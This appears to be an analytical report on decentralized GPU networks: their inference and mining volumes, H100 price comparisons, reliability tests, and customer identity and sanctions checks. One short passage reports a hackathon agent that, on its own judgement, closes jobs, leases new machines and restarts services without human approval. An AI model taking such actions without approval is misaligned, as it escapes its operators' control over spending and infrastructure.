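Murty describes AkashML as "built entirely on decentralized GPUs" but doesn't break this down by host. The announcement mentions more than 65 data centers in one place and more than 80 in another. Akash averaged 63 active hosts that quarter, so the lower number looks like a count of the whole network, including hosts that may never have served an AkashML request. The higher number is hard to explain unless some hosts have several sites or AkashML also uses machines outside the network.

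Akash had enough GPUs for the claim to be possible. Customers were renting an average of 84 in the first quarter, so 20,000 tokens a second would be only about 240 per GPU. The August volume works out to about 300,000 tokens a second, which would be about 2,500 for each of the 119 GPUs that customers were renting in June. Data-center GPUs can reach that rate when they serve many people at once and most of the tokens are input, which takes less computation than output, but gaming cards would have more trouble.

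Revenue figures are also roughly consistent. Leases across the network brought in about $2,800 a day in the first quarter, well above what 1.7 billion tokens would have earned at the Llama prices. Rentals recovered by June, while AkashML was growing. But other customers could have caused the recovery, and AkashML also sells directly to people who don't use OpenRouter.

None of this shows what share of AkashML's tokens came from Akash hosts. Overclock could largely settle the question by publishing the blockchain addresses that AkashML uses to lease machines. Anyone could then add up its leases and compare them with its traffic.

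### Other inference on crypto networks

Venice, which sells access to AI models with an emphasis on privacy, is a larger crypto-related seller of inference than AkashML. EconoTimes reports that seven "crypto-native" providers processed 226 billion tokens a day in October, 7.5 times as many as in January. Venice handled about 87 billion of them through OpenRouter. If the group's total can be compared with OpenRouter's, it was only a little over 1% of OpenRouter's September traffic, and the group had been growing more slowly than the market.

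A provider's connection to crypto also doesn't show whose GPUs it uses. Murty names Venice as an Akash customer, so Akash hosts may have generated some of Venice's tokens, but the tokens are counted by provider, not by the machines that generated them. Adding all 226 billion tokens to the networks' inference business would therefore overstate its size.

Some inference runs on computers in people's homes. Darkbloom pays owners of idle Macs to serve AI models, and Vantage recorded 10.5 billion tokens and about $800 in sales for it on August 26. This is good evidence that the idea works technically, but not that it pays well. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day. Akash built Homenode for the same kind of work.

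Allen and colleagues expect these GPUs to be best suited to inference that doesn't need an immediate response, such as summarizing meetings or reviewing documents. Some AI research assistants may take up to 30 minutes to reply, so a slow connection to a cheap GPU hardly matters. Voice assistants are a worse fit because people notice even short delays.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs more memory than inference but often still fits on one machine. With a widely used training method, each weight takes up about 16 bytes, because the GPU has to store the weight, its latest update and several running averages. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, not counting the data, which is too much for a single H100 but fits on a server with several. Customers can also freeze the model and train a small set of added weights, which is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning.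 Many jobs then fit on one gaming card.

Nobody has counted the fine-tuning jobs on any of these networks. Hosts could often recognize such a job, but they have no reason to keep records. Javed describes one example of small-scale training, in which two students from the University of Massachusetts Amherst built a camera system for controlling a computer with hand gestures at a 24-hour competition. They trained their own models during the event, using several Akash GPUs in parallel. These marketplaces can easily handle jobs that need a few GPUs for a few hours.

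### Hosting AI agents

An AI agent consists of a program and an AI model, which may run in different places. The program keeps track of the task, stores notes and operates other software, all of which an ordinary processor can handle. The model, which decides what to do next, needs a GPU, so much of agents' GPU work is counted as inference in the statistics.

Akash Agents, which community member Sandeep Narahari built in early 2026, follows this pattern. The customer supplies an access key for AkashML and another for Akash's Console, picks an agent and starts it with one click. The choices at launch were Hermes, from the AI developer Nous Research, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord. Akash had first offered OpenClaw as a ready-made job in Console.

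Javed doesn't say how many people use Akash Agents. OpenClaw collected 145,000 "stars" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but those measure interest in the software wherever it runs, not just on Akash. Javed presents the Console version as a way to run a private assistant without giving up control of one's data. This overstates the privacy of an ordinary lease, which doesn't hide the assistant's data from the host.

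The large token counts for inference could come from a small number of customers, because agents can use many tokens without anyone typing. Osuri estimates that an agent uses 10 to 40 times as many tokens as a person using a model directly. At a competition that Akash co-hosted in February, one team used a model on AkashML to build an agent that checked medical documents for errors every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. If each check took 2,000 tokens, about 300 such agents would account for all 1.7 billion of AkashML's daily tokens on OpenRouter.

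Another team at the event used a model to monitor running services. When the model was more than 70% confident that a service had failed, it closed the job, leased another machine and restarted the service there without human approval.

### Cryptocurrency mining

Mining competes with AI for GPUs when customers rent them to mine or hosts take them off the market to mine. Both became attractive again in spring 2026 because of Pearl, a new blockchain. Philpot (2026), writing for the mining publication Hashrate Index, dates Pearl's launch to April 27 and the rush of miners to late May.

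Bitcoin miners compete to find a hash below a certain target, and their calculations have no other use. Miners on the Pearl blockchain multiply large tables of numbers, as AI models do. Pearl's promoters say the same electricity can therefore run AI and secure the blockchain. Together AI, which sells AI computing, announced that training and inference could produce Pearl's token, PRL, "at no additional cost".

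*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) examined whether miners were doing any AI work. A Pearl miner starts with two tables of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and computes a hash of them. The miner then adds noise derived from that hash, multiplies the tables, and hashes pieces of the result in the hope of meeting the target. Other computers check that the multiplication is correct, but not where the numbers came from, so random numbers work as well as the weights of an AI model. Pearl's designers had acknowledged that miners choose their own numbers, and Pearl's sample program fills the tables at random.

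On May 30 and 31, Basu collected data on 8,012 workers, which are machines connected to a mining pool, where members share rewards. These workers belonged to the 15 most active miners in AlphaPool, which had about 21% of Pearl's total computing power. Judging by their speed, about 96% were probably gaming cards, though the A100 falls in the same range. Only 3.6% were at least as fast as an H100. Basu concluded that all of them could have run AI models.

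Basu then inspected alpha-miner, the dominant mining program. It contained 4,803 recognizable pieces of text related to mining and none related to common AI software. When Basu ran it, it used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of memory, while inference at that scale would need 16 to 40. It also used the GPU's processor heavily and its memory bandwidth lightly, which is the reverse of what inference usually does. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that alpha-miner does no AI work, although Basu concedes that a programmer can hide text inside a program.

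The evidence that the 8,012 workers did no AI work is weaker, because Basu saw their speeds but not their software. They did no AI work only if they were running alpha-miner or something like it, which is likely but unproven. Basu also estimates that the whole network had the power of about 320,000 RTX 3090s, drew 112 megawatts and produced "zero useful AI computation". That last claim extends the finding to pools Basu didn't examine.

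Miners had a good reason not to run AI inference. Basu estimates that running it alongside mining would cut mining speed by 10% to 30%. A rented RTX 4090 earned about 67 cents an hour from mining when PRL cost 76 cents, so inference would have had to bring in 7 to 20 cents an hour to make up for the lost mining income. That isn't much, but it requires a paying customer, and miners don't need one if they use random numbers instead.

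It is unclear how profitable mining was. By Basu's table, it roughly broke even on an RTX 3090 at 76 cents per PRL and earned two to three times its cost on every card at the May 28 peak of $1.70. But in Basu's own trial, renting several RTX 3090s for about eight hours cost $5.70 and earned only 1.25 PRL. At the rental prices, that bought 20 to 34 GPU-hours, which should have earned 5 to 9 PRL according to the table, though the pool may not have paid out everything by then.

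### What mining did to prices on Vast.ai

Basu used Vast.ai's public price history to look for effects on people renting GPUs for other purposes. On budget GPUs, utilization rose from 57% to 94% and prices rose by 38%. These are some of the cards Basu lists:

| GPU | Hourly price before | Hourly price after | Utilization before | Utilization after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $0.05 | $0.09 | 56% | 92% |
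| RTX 3080 | $0.09 | $0.12 | 49% | 95% |
| RTX 3090 | $0.15 | $0.20 | 60% | 97% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.34 | $0.51 | 64% | 97% |

Demand for AI was rising at the same time, so Basu compared budget GPUs with H100s and H200s, which fewer miners used. H100 and H200 prices rose by about 15%. Basu attributes that much of the 38% rise in budget GPU prices to general demand, and the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. Basu made no such comparison for utilization.

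Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without Pearl, prices for both groups would have risen by the same percentage. Basu supports this by noting that budget prices had been stable for six months, but that doesn't show that the two groups' prices had moved together. If H100 prices were already climbing during those months, the trends differed before anyone mined Pearl. The groups also have different customers. A sudden rise in demand for small models that run on gaming cards would raise budget prices but not H100 prices, and the increase would be wrongly attributed to mining. Some miners did use H100s, and if they raised those prices too, 23 points is too low an estimate of mining's effect.

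The timing is better evidence. The median price of an RTX 3090 on Vast.ai had been about 15 cents an hour for half a year. Alpha-miner became public on May 15, and within two weeks the price rose from 14.5 to 27.6 cents. This 90% rise is much larger than the table shows, perhaps because the table averages over a longer period. Utilization had already climbed from 57% to 77% before May 15. Basu attributes this to Pearl's launch, which the paper dates to March, but if Philpot's date is correct, something else may have started the increase. Mining probably caused much of the jump in late May, but the 23-point figure is a rough guess.

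Basu also puts the cost to GPU renters at $600,000 a year. This assumes that customers rent all of roughly 2,000 budget machines around the clock and that the higher prices last for a year. Basu calls it a deadweight loss, but most of it is a transfer, because the hosts receive the extra rent. The waste is the electricity and any research people gave up because they couldn't afford a GPU.

Vast.ai has no token, so these results don't directly measure any of the token networks, but the same incentives apply there. Akash customers can run a mining program in a container as easily as an AI model, and any host can compare its rental income with what mining would pay. Basu cites a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl and reported making $220 a day, or $44 per card. The median rent for that card on Vast.ai was $1.20 an hour, or less than $29 a day even if the card is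 never idle.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. Most of Akash's rented GPUs were data-center cards that token holders had paid for under fixed contracts, so their hosts couldn't simply switch to mining. Networks that reward hosts for being available give them another reason to stay. Akash's rentals recovered between the first quarter and late June, a period that includes both the Pearl rush and AkashML's growth, and it isn't clear from the public figures how much each contributed. Basu points out that mining has a recognizable pattern of constant heavy computation with little data going in or out. A host could therefore often identify it without reading the customer's program.

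Since the study, Pearl Research has begun selling inference. Its share of OpenRouter's traffic rose by 0.7 percentage points in a week, according to Vantage's November 27 data. Pearl's miners may not be running that inference. In the arrangement Basu described in June, Together AI ran a discounted model on its own GPUs and funded the discount with income from PRL.

### Training large models

Scattered GPUs are least suited to training large models. Newer methods help by letting each machine work alone for many steps before sharing its updates, and by compressing those updates. If the machines in the earlier example shared updates every 500 steps, the 112 seconds of waiting would average about 0.2 seconds per step.

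Several projects have trained models on machines in different places. Allen and colleagues list a 10-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect trained in November 2024, a 40-billion-weight model trained on the Psyche network, and Covenant-72B, the largest they know of on DePIN hardware. They add that such projects rarely report their total costs, so it isn't clear whether any of them saved money compared with using a single data center. The "decentralized" machines may also be in a few professional data centers. DeMo, the training method used on Psyche, was designed mainly for that situation.

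These projects don't show how much training takes place on Akash, io.net, Render or Aethir. Murty names Prime Intellect as an early Akash customer but doesn't say what it used the GPUs for. Akash customers were renting so few GPUs in early 2026 that any training there must have been limited to fairly small models or fine-tuning existing ones.

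## How do price and reliability compare with ordinary GPU clouds?

An H100, the GPU that most price comparisons use, costs about 60% less on Akash than at Amazon's list price, but only about a third less than at Lambda, a specialist GPU cloud. Vast.ai, which has no token, seems to be cheaper than Akash. The lower prices on decentralized marketplaces also come with fewer guarantees. Outside testers who tried to rent from several of these marketplaces in 2025 often couldn't get a working machine.

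### The price of an H100

*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a comparison on Akash's website, lists the average price of an H100 on Akash as $2.73 an hour on November 3, with bids from $2.04 to $3.16. The competitors' prices date from September 12. For Vast.ai, the comparison lists only an interruptible rate, which is cheap because the host can take the machine back at short notice, so the table below uses Vast.ai's on-demand price for June from GPUPriceBook's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026). The table also includes an October price for RunPod from Spheron, another GPU seller. All prices in the table are for on-demand rental of the SXM version of the H100, which comes in servers with fast links between the GPUs.

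| Seller | Type | Price per GPU-hour | Date in 2026 | Akash's $2.73 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (eight GPUs) | Large cloud | $12.29 | September | 78% lower |
| Google Cloud (eight GPUs) | Large cloud | $11.06 | September | 75% lower |
| AWS | Large cloud | $6.88 | September | 60% lower |
| CoreWeave (eight GPUs) | Specialist cloud | $6.16 | September | 56% lower |
| Lambda | Specialist cloud | $3.99 | September | 32% lower |
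| RunPod | Specialist cloud | $3.99 | October | 32% lower |
| Vast.ai | Marketplace without a token | $1.93 | June | 41% higher |

The different dates matter somewhat because prices were rising. The median H100 price on GetDeploying, a price tracker that Narahari cites, rose about 10% in the 90 days to September. If Lambda's price had kept rising at that rate until November, Akash's saving would be about 35%. Vast.ai's price would have had to rise 41% since June to match Akash's.

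List prices also overstate what many customers of the large clouds pay. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, gives $5.97 an hour for AWS H100s reserved and paid for in advance. Interruptible machines at AWS and Azure commonly cost 60% to 80% less than on-demand ones, according to Narahari. An interruptible H100 at AWS would then cost $1.38 to $2.75 an hour, so a customer who can tolerate interruptions may save nothing by moving to Akash.

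Some ordinary clouds undercut Akash even on demand. GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) lists Vultr's H100 SXM at about $2.30 in June, and GMI Cloud advertises the same GPU from $2.40 in an undated price list. These prices may have risen since.

The saving can also be much larger than the table shows. Someone who needs one GPU but has to rent Google's group of eight would pay about $88 an hour, or 32 times the price of one on Akash.

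According to GPUPriceBook, large clouds charge more because they sell whole eight-GPU machines with support included. That can't be the full explanation, because AWS charges the same $6.88 per GPU whether a customer rents one or eight. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, argued in March 2025 that large clouds charge more because they mainly serve big companies, which rarely rent from small newcomers.

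### Where the 85% comes from

*The Rise of Decentralized Compute*, a guest post by Todd on Akash's blog, advertises prices "up to 85% lower". For an H100 at $2.73 to be 85% cheaper, a competitor would have to charge $18.20, far more than any seller in the table does. Even Akash's lowest bid in November was 83% below Azure's price, the highest in the table.

Javed claims that getting answers from models on AkashML, a different product, costs 70% to 85% less than using AWS SageMaker (Amazon's service for building and running models) or OpenAI. The example compares $15 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 with $2 to $4 for open models on AkashML. Much of that saving comes from choosing a different model, and other companies sell the same open models. The $2 to $4 figure also conflicts with AkashML's launch prices for Llama 3.3 70B, which were well under a dollar.

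Narahari more modestly claims that marketplaces and specialist clouds both often charge at most half what the large clouds charge. The table supports this for most of the sellers. But if an ordinary specialist cloud offers a similar discount, the discount doesn't depend on decentralization or a token.

### What happened when testers tried to rent

SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) rates 84 GPU clouds, tested in August and September 2025, on ten criteria that include price, security, reliability and networking. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts Akash, Aethir, Hyperbolic, Salad, Clore and GPU.net in the "Underperforming" category, and Vast.ai one step higher at Bronze, the lowest rating the firm recommends. OVHcloud and Hetzner, two established European hosting companies, are also "Underperforming", so a poor rating doesn't necessarily reflect decentralization. The list doesn't include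 io.net or Render.

After failing to get any GPU on Akash, Nanos and colleagues judged the network "basically not ready for any workloads". They don't mention their price ceiling, and a low one could have deterred hosts. But Akash's subsidized H200s often had no customer that year, so the testers could reasonably have expected to get the one they requested.

Aethir offered no self-service, so customers had to fill out a form to buy GPU time, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Aethir*. The company also had no security attestation, meaning an outside auditor's report on its safeguards, not the signed hardware report used in confidential computing. The reviewers thought Aethir's model suited cloud gaming but hadn't yet become popular for AI.

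GPU.net, a crypto-focused marketplace, advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 suppliers, with H100s at $2.15 an hour. Nanos, Nishball and Patel got booking errors when they tried to rent the SXM versions of the H100 and H200 (*GPU.net*). They were able to rent an H100 with the slower PCIe connection and a machine with two L40S cards, each in about two minutes. One machine lacked GPU drivers and the other lacked Docker, the standard software for running containers. The H100 was in a Montreal data center run by Hyperstack, an ordinary cloud that also rents out H100s directly.

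Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Hyperbolic* that they had an H100 running on Hyperbolic, a decentralized marketplace, in under 25 seconds, the fastest start in all of the firm's tests. Then connections kept dropping, machines went into an "Unknown status", and eventually the testers couldn't start or reach any machine. They couldn't tell whether Hyperbolic or the data center behind it was to blame.

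In *Clore*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they had trouble even signing up for Clore, which is built around a token. They had more success with Vast.ai. In *Vast.ai*, they report that the machine they rented in Czechia worked, although they had to set up remote access by hand and never learned for certain who owned it. They regard each new rental on such a marketplace as a gamble on reliability. Cankaya's successful experiments on Vast.ai are further evidence that a marketplace GPU can work properly once it is running.

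These tests are more than a year old and involved only a few attempts on each service. SemiAnalysis also has a possible conflict of interest, because its founder, Dylan Patel, has invested in Fluidstack, one of the clouds it rates (Scott, 2026, *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*). This is a reason to be cautious about the order at the top of the ranking, but it has little bearing on whether a test machine started.

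In September 2026, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) published a newer edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0*. It reviewed 77 providers but ranked them on managed clusters, which are groups of linked GPUs that the cloud company sets up and maintains. The ranking is intended for customers with a million dollars or more to spend, so it is a poor guide for someone who wants one cheap GPU. The summary discusses the ratings of 11 companies, none of them a token network. Standards also rose, and only 19 providers earned Bronze or better, compared with 37 in the second edition.

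### What customers give up

Ordinary clouds often guarantee by contract that machines will be available for a certain share of the time, and credit customers if availability falls short. A guarantee of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, while 99% allows more than seven hours. Paying more doesn't always buy a clear guarantee. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists unclear guarantees among the common faults of Bronze-rated clouds. An Akash customer can stop paying a failed host within seconds by closing the lease, but the lease doesn't compensate for lost work.

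Javed acknowledges that some Akash leases ended unexpectedly when customers' escrow accounts ran out, and that this was one of customers' main frustrations. Akash responded with email alerts for low balances. Community volunteers handle an estimated 70% of Akash's help requests on the chat service Discord.

Even the best clouds can be slow to recover. When SemiAnalysis deliberately caused a fault in a rack at Nebius, one of its two top-rated clouds, the system detected the fault immediately and restored the server without human help, but recovery took eight hours and 40 minutes. An Akash customer whose job fits on one machine could restart it elsewhere in minutes if another host bids, but a customer training a model on hundreds of linked GPUs doesn't have that option.

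Fast links between GPUs matter little for a job that runs on one GPU. GMI Cloud recommends the cheaper PCIe version of the H100 for inference, batch processing and light fine-tuning, but warns of severe slowdowns when more than two to four of these cards must exchange data constantly.

Hospitals and banks have a harder time doing without security certification, because their own rules may require it. Vast.ai claims to meet SOC 2, a common auditing standard, and Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Salad Cloud* that Salad has the first level of it. But a certificate for the marketplace doesn't guarantee that every host is secure, and the host may be able to read the customer's data.

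Narahari argues that the large clouds' certifications, global reach and managed services are worth paying for only if a customer needs them. This argument is persuasive for students and small companies with public data. But Narahari goes too far in saying that Akash offers close to interruptible prices "without the interruption risk", because an Akash host can also end a lease.

### When a cheap GPU costs more

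*How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) counts downtime as part of the price. For a single GPU, the simplest way to do this is to divide the hourly price by the share of paid hours that produce useful work. If a customer on Akash loses one hour in five to failures and repeated work, each useful hour costs $3.41 ($2.73 ÷ 0.8). That is about the same as the $3.39 median across the 53 providers that GetDeploying tracks. If customers lost 32% of their hours on Akash and none on Lambda, Akash would no longer be cheaper.

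Many jobs lose far less than that. Suppose a fine-tuning job saves its progress every hour and the machine fails once a day. Each failure destroys half an hour of work on average, or about 2% of the day. This raises the real price to only about $2.79, not counting the time spent restarting. Rendering jobs also lose little when a machine fails.

The owner of a chatbot that has to answer customers at any hour could rent two H100s from separate Akash hosts in case one fails. The pair would cost $5.46 an hour, which is less than one H100 at AWS but more than one at Lambda.

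### The shortage and the supply of idle GPUs

In early 2026, on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out, and customers who had them wouldn't give them up, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. The shortage continued into the autumn. In August, Gerut reported that even CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. CoreWeave's order backlog had grown to $132.5 billion by the end of September.

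GPUPriceBook nevertheless wrote in June that renting an H100 had "never been cheaper". Posted prices may have been misleading, since customers can't rent at a low price if the seller has no GPUs left. SemiAnalysis's contract prices are better evidence of what customers were paying.

The shortage weakened the argument that decentralized networks can draw on idle hardware, at least for the best GPUs. An owner who signs a one-year contract at the March price of $2.35 an hour gets paid for every hour. At Akash's November price of $2.73, the same owner would need to keep the GPU rented 86% of the time to earn as much, before any fees. In 2025 customers rented Akash's subsidized H100s only 59% of the time, which would bring in an average of $1.61 an hour at that price. If the contract price is instead within the range Narahari gives for April, $2.10 to $2.70, the owner would need to keep the GPU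 rented between 77% and 99% of the time to break even.

H100 owners therefore had good reason to rent out their GPUs elsewhere unless a network paid them to stay, as Akash's token holders did. Javed conceded that a shortage of H100s was limiting Akash's growth. Akash struggled to find replacements when its contracts with hosts ended in early 2026.

Gaming cards were less affected at first, because few companies would sign a year's contract for a single card in someone's home. Many were idle until the mining rush that spring pushed up their prices on Vast.ai. The shortage probably also sent some customers to Akash, which still had data-center GPUs. That would help explain why utilization of its subsidized GPUs rose then.

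## Who checks the identity of customers?

A customer can lease a GPU on Akash with a crypto wallet and some tokens, and can open an io.net account with just an email address. Neither requires an identity document. But customers leave information with several parties, most of which could refuse service to someone they recognized.

### Where someone could recognize a customer

| Point | Information about the customer | How long it lasts | Who could refuse service |
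|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Wallet address, prices, times of leases | Permanently, in public | Each host, by not bidding |
| Website or console | Login, network address, type of browser | As long as the operator keeps it | The operator |
| Payment | Name on a card, or a wallet address | In bank, exchange or blockchain records | Card company, exchange or stablecoin issuer |
| Host | Wallet address, containers, network traffic | As long as the host keeps logs | The host |
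| Reseller | Accounts and requests of its own customers | As long as the reseller keeps it | The reseller |

Akash's protocol identifies a customer only by a wallet address, which anyone can create for free without giving a name. The US Treasury publishes some addresses that belong to people under sanctions, and a host could check the address on each order against that list before bidding. This would catch only customers who used a listed address, and a new one takes seconds to make. The public record is more useful afterward, because if investigators learn who owns an address, they can look up every lease it ever took.

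Websites also receive their visitors' IP addresses, which show roughly where visitors are unless they use a VPN, which relays traffic through another location. Under Akash Network's *Privacy Policy*, in force since January 2023, the Decentralized Cloud Foundation in the Cayman Islands collects IP addresses, device details and wallet addresses through its websites. It keeps account data indefinitely unless someone asks it to delete them. Overclock Labs holds the data of people who rent out GPUs from home, according to Akash's *Privacy Policy* for Homenode. Customers who run their own copy of Console Air can avoid logging in to a company's website, but whoever operates the computer that passes their transactions to the blockchain can still log an IP address.

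io.net has more to go on. *IO ID*, its guide to customer accounts, describes a profile with a full name, a time zone, connected wallets and a billing history. Customers type in the name themselves and can change it in their settings. io.net's *Privacy Policy* of September 2023 adds IP addresses and access times, and lets the company disclose personal information when the law requires it.

When a customer pays by card, their bank has normally already checked their identity, and the marketplace relies on that check instead of repeating it. Crypto exchanges often check identity too, and can see the address to which a customer withdraws tokens. If the tokens then pass through other people's wallets, it becomes harder to link the exchange's customer to the person who rents the GPU.

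Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the USDC at a particular address, even if it doesn't know whose address it is. This could stop a payment to io.net. Akash customers now pay by card or with AKT, and no company can freeze AKT in the same way.

An Akash host can see the customer's wallet address, the manifest, and the network addresses that connect to the running program. On io.net, the company may be better able than the host to tell where a customer is. io.net's *Overview* of its technical design describes a server that relays traffic between the customer and the host, so the host would see a connection from io.net's server rather than from the customer.

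### What the five networks ask for

This table separates what customers must provide from what the networks ask of hosts. "Unclear" marks points with no dated evidence either way, including all of Render's practices.

| Network | Customer sign-up | Payment | Identity document from customers | Sanctions clause or blocked countries | Checks on hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | Wallet for direct leases; Console manages one for card users (2026) | AKT or card (since March 2026) | None for direct leases (2026) | Clause for home hosts (February 2026); for customers, unclear | Home hosts give name, email and wallet (February 2026) |
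| io.net | Google, Apple or GitHub login, or emailed code (December 2026) | Card, USDC or io.net's token (April 2026) | None among the sign-up steps (December 2026) | No cards from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria (April 2026) | Hardware tests and a deposit; three wallets (since April 2025) |
| Render | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aethir | Form to request GPU time (2025) | Unclear | Only to claim or withdraw earned tokens (undated) | Sanctioned places, for people withdrawing tokens (undated) | Speed tests, named contacts; no GPUs from China or sanctioned places (September 2025) |
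| Vast.ai | Unclear | Card, Coinbase or crypto.com (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Customers generally see only a host's location (2025) |

Aethir has the most thorough identity check in the table, but it covers people who take money out. Aethir's *Complete KYC Verfication* requires anyone who claims or withdraws tokens earned through its products to submit an identity document and pass a liveness test, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. A company can instead go through a business check, which also covers its shareholders and the officer who applies. Aethir cites anti-money-laundering rules. The requirement doesn't mention customers who rent GPUs, although Aethir's sales staff presumably learn something about them from the form that Nanos and colleagues came across.

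io.net collects less about its hosts' identities and more about their hardware. Hosts who want availability rewards have to connect at least three Solana wallets, according to *IO Cloud Payments*, and must control the wallets themselves. io.net doesn't accept deposit addresses at exchanges because hosts have to interact with a program on the blockchain to claim their rewards. As a side effect, the rewards don't go straight to an account whose owner an exchange has already identified.

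Hosts face stricter checks than customers partly because hosts receive money and may report fake GPUs to get it, as io.net found in 2024. A customer who pays in advance poses less financial risk to the marketplace, whatever the job is.

### A promise and a check

Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode require anyone renting out a home GPU to promise that they are not a "Prohibited Person". The term covers anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list, anyone connecting from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or certain occupied regions of Ukraine, and citizens of those places wherever they live. But hosts sign up with only a name, an email address, a password and a wallet, none of which proves citizenship.

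The clause gives Overclock Labs grounds to close an account if the company later learns that the customer wasn't eligible. It may also discourage honest people who realize they aren't eligible, but it provides no way to detect someone who ignores it.

AITECH, another marketplace with a token, describes checks that could identify sanctioned users even if they don't disclose their status. According to AITECH's *Prohibited Jurisdictions and Sanctions Compliance*, an outside company screens all users against American, European and United Nations sanctions lists, and AITECH blocks IP addresses from restricted places. These checks can also fail, because a user could give a false name that nobody verifies or hide their location with a VPN, though AITECH says it detects attempts to get around the IP block.

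io.net is somewhere in between. *What payment methods does io.net accept?*, a company page from April 2026, lists IP-based risk scores, a limit of five transactions an hour for new accounts and a manual review of first-time deposits of $1,000 or more. io.net classes these as fraud prevention, and they seem better designed to catch stolen cards than sanctioned users. At the page's price of $2.20 an hour for an H100, a deposit of $999 would pay for eight of them for more than two days.

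The list of five blocked countries applies to card payments. On the same page, io.net recommends crypto for international customers, sets no maximum for USDC deposits and lists no countries where those deposits are blocked. Refusing cards from the five countries therefore doesn't by itself keep their residents out, though io.net may block them another way, such as through the risk scores.

The page may also be out of date. On it, io.net promises to absorb the cost of card payments, but *IO ID* mentions a 3% fee. The fraud checks may have changed too.

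None of these five networks' blocked-country lists would stop a customer from China. A company headquartered there may be subject to export restrictions without being sanctioned, so it could truthfully accept a sanctions clause. To identify such a company, a marketplace would have to ask where its customers are headquartered and who owns them. Aethir refuses GPUs located in China, but that rule does not restrict who can rent its GPUs.

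Aethir's *Decentralized GPU Compute* advertises the network as a way to "eliminate geopolitical AI risks arising from GPU export controls and sanctions" while complying with local regulations. This could just mean that customers won't lose access when one country's supply of chips runs out. But having hosts in many countries doesn't ensure that a company complies with the law, because some restrictions depend on who the customer is.

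### Ordinary clouds may ask for little more

A small customer at an ordinary cloud often needs only an email address and a card. DigitalOcean explains in *Why do I need to enter a payment method?* (last checked in March 2026) that it uses payment details to verify identity and keep out spammers and bots. Customers who connect PayPal make a small payment in advance for the same purpose. This isn't much stricter than paying io.net by card.

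Google is stricter about making the details match. If a sign-up fails, Google Cloud tells the person to check that their name, billing address and contact details exactly match their bank's records. If Google still can't verify the payment method, it may ask for an image of the card or a bank statement, which it deletes after 90 days, according to Google's *Verify payment information to continue*. These checks are meant to show that the person owns the card, so someone who uses their own card on behalf of a forbidden customer would pass.

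Specialist GPU clouds rely on customers' promises too. Runpod's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses among the information that customers may provide. Runpod also has a sanctions clause, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, and can close an account if the customer's statements are false. GMI Cloud's *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* also relies on the customer's word, but it requires customers to vouch for their affiliates, contractors and end users as well as themselves.

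Some centralized providers also accept crypto. Cloudflare, for example, takes USDC through the payment company Stripe. An AI agent can open a Cloudflare account for someone who doesn't have one, but according to Cloudflare, the platform that handles the request vouches for that person's identity. On io.net, an agent needs a key from an existing account. It can then add up to $10,000 in USDC at a time, although according to *Agent Cloud*, it will first ask for the owner's approval. That approval doesn't necessarily mean anyone has checked who the owner is.

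Sellers check large customers more closely, often because the seller is taking a financial risk. io.net lets customers pay 30 days after receiving an invoice only if they spend at least $5,000 a month, are registered companies, pass a credit check and sign a contract. A seller needs to know whom to pursue if a bill goes unpaid, but has much less reason to identify a customer who pays in advance.

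According to *Start using IO Cloud*, customers who want io.net to set up linked machines as a managed cluster must email its sales team with some details of their project. They must do the same to use confidential computing, which hides a customer's program from the host.

io.net has advertised its lighter process as an advantage, complaining that companies like AWS often want detailed identity information and long contracts. For a large order on credit, the difference may be small, since io.net wants a contract too. It is greater for large orders that customers pay for in advance. io.net allows card payments of up to $10,000 at a time, enough at the April price to rent eight H100s for more than three weeks, and it offers bonus credit to self-service customers who add that much or more.

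Akash's direct lease is still the clearest difference, because the host may know the customer only by a new wallet address. DigitalOcean and the customer's bank each have an account they can close.

### Who knows whom when there is a reseller?

Suppose Maria pays a start-up $20 a month for a chatbot. The start-up runs an open model on a GPU in Poland, which it leases through Akash with its own wallet. Maria types a question, the host's machine generates the answer, and the start-up shows it to her.

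| Party | Knows who Maria is? | Can read her question? | Knows who the start-up is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up | Name and email on her account | Yes | Yes |
| Maria's bank | Yes | No | Yes, as the seller |
| Anyone reading Akash's blockchain | No | No | Only as a wallet address |
| The host in Poland | No, unless her question identifies her | Yes, unless protected hardware prevents it | As a wallet address, possibly more from its containers and traffic |

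If Maria were under sanctions, the start-up and her bank would have the best chance of noticing. The host could check the start-up's wallet against every sanctions list and still miss her, because she isn't the one leasing the GPU. The host might notice if she asked for something dangerous, but it wouldn't know whom to report.

The blockchain doesn't show that Maria exists either. It records that the start-up leased one GPU for a month, and that record is the same whether the chatbot has one user or a thousand.

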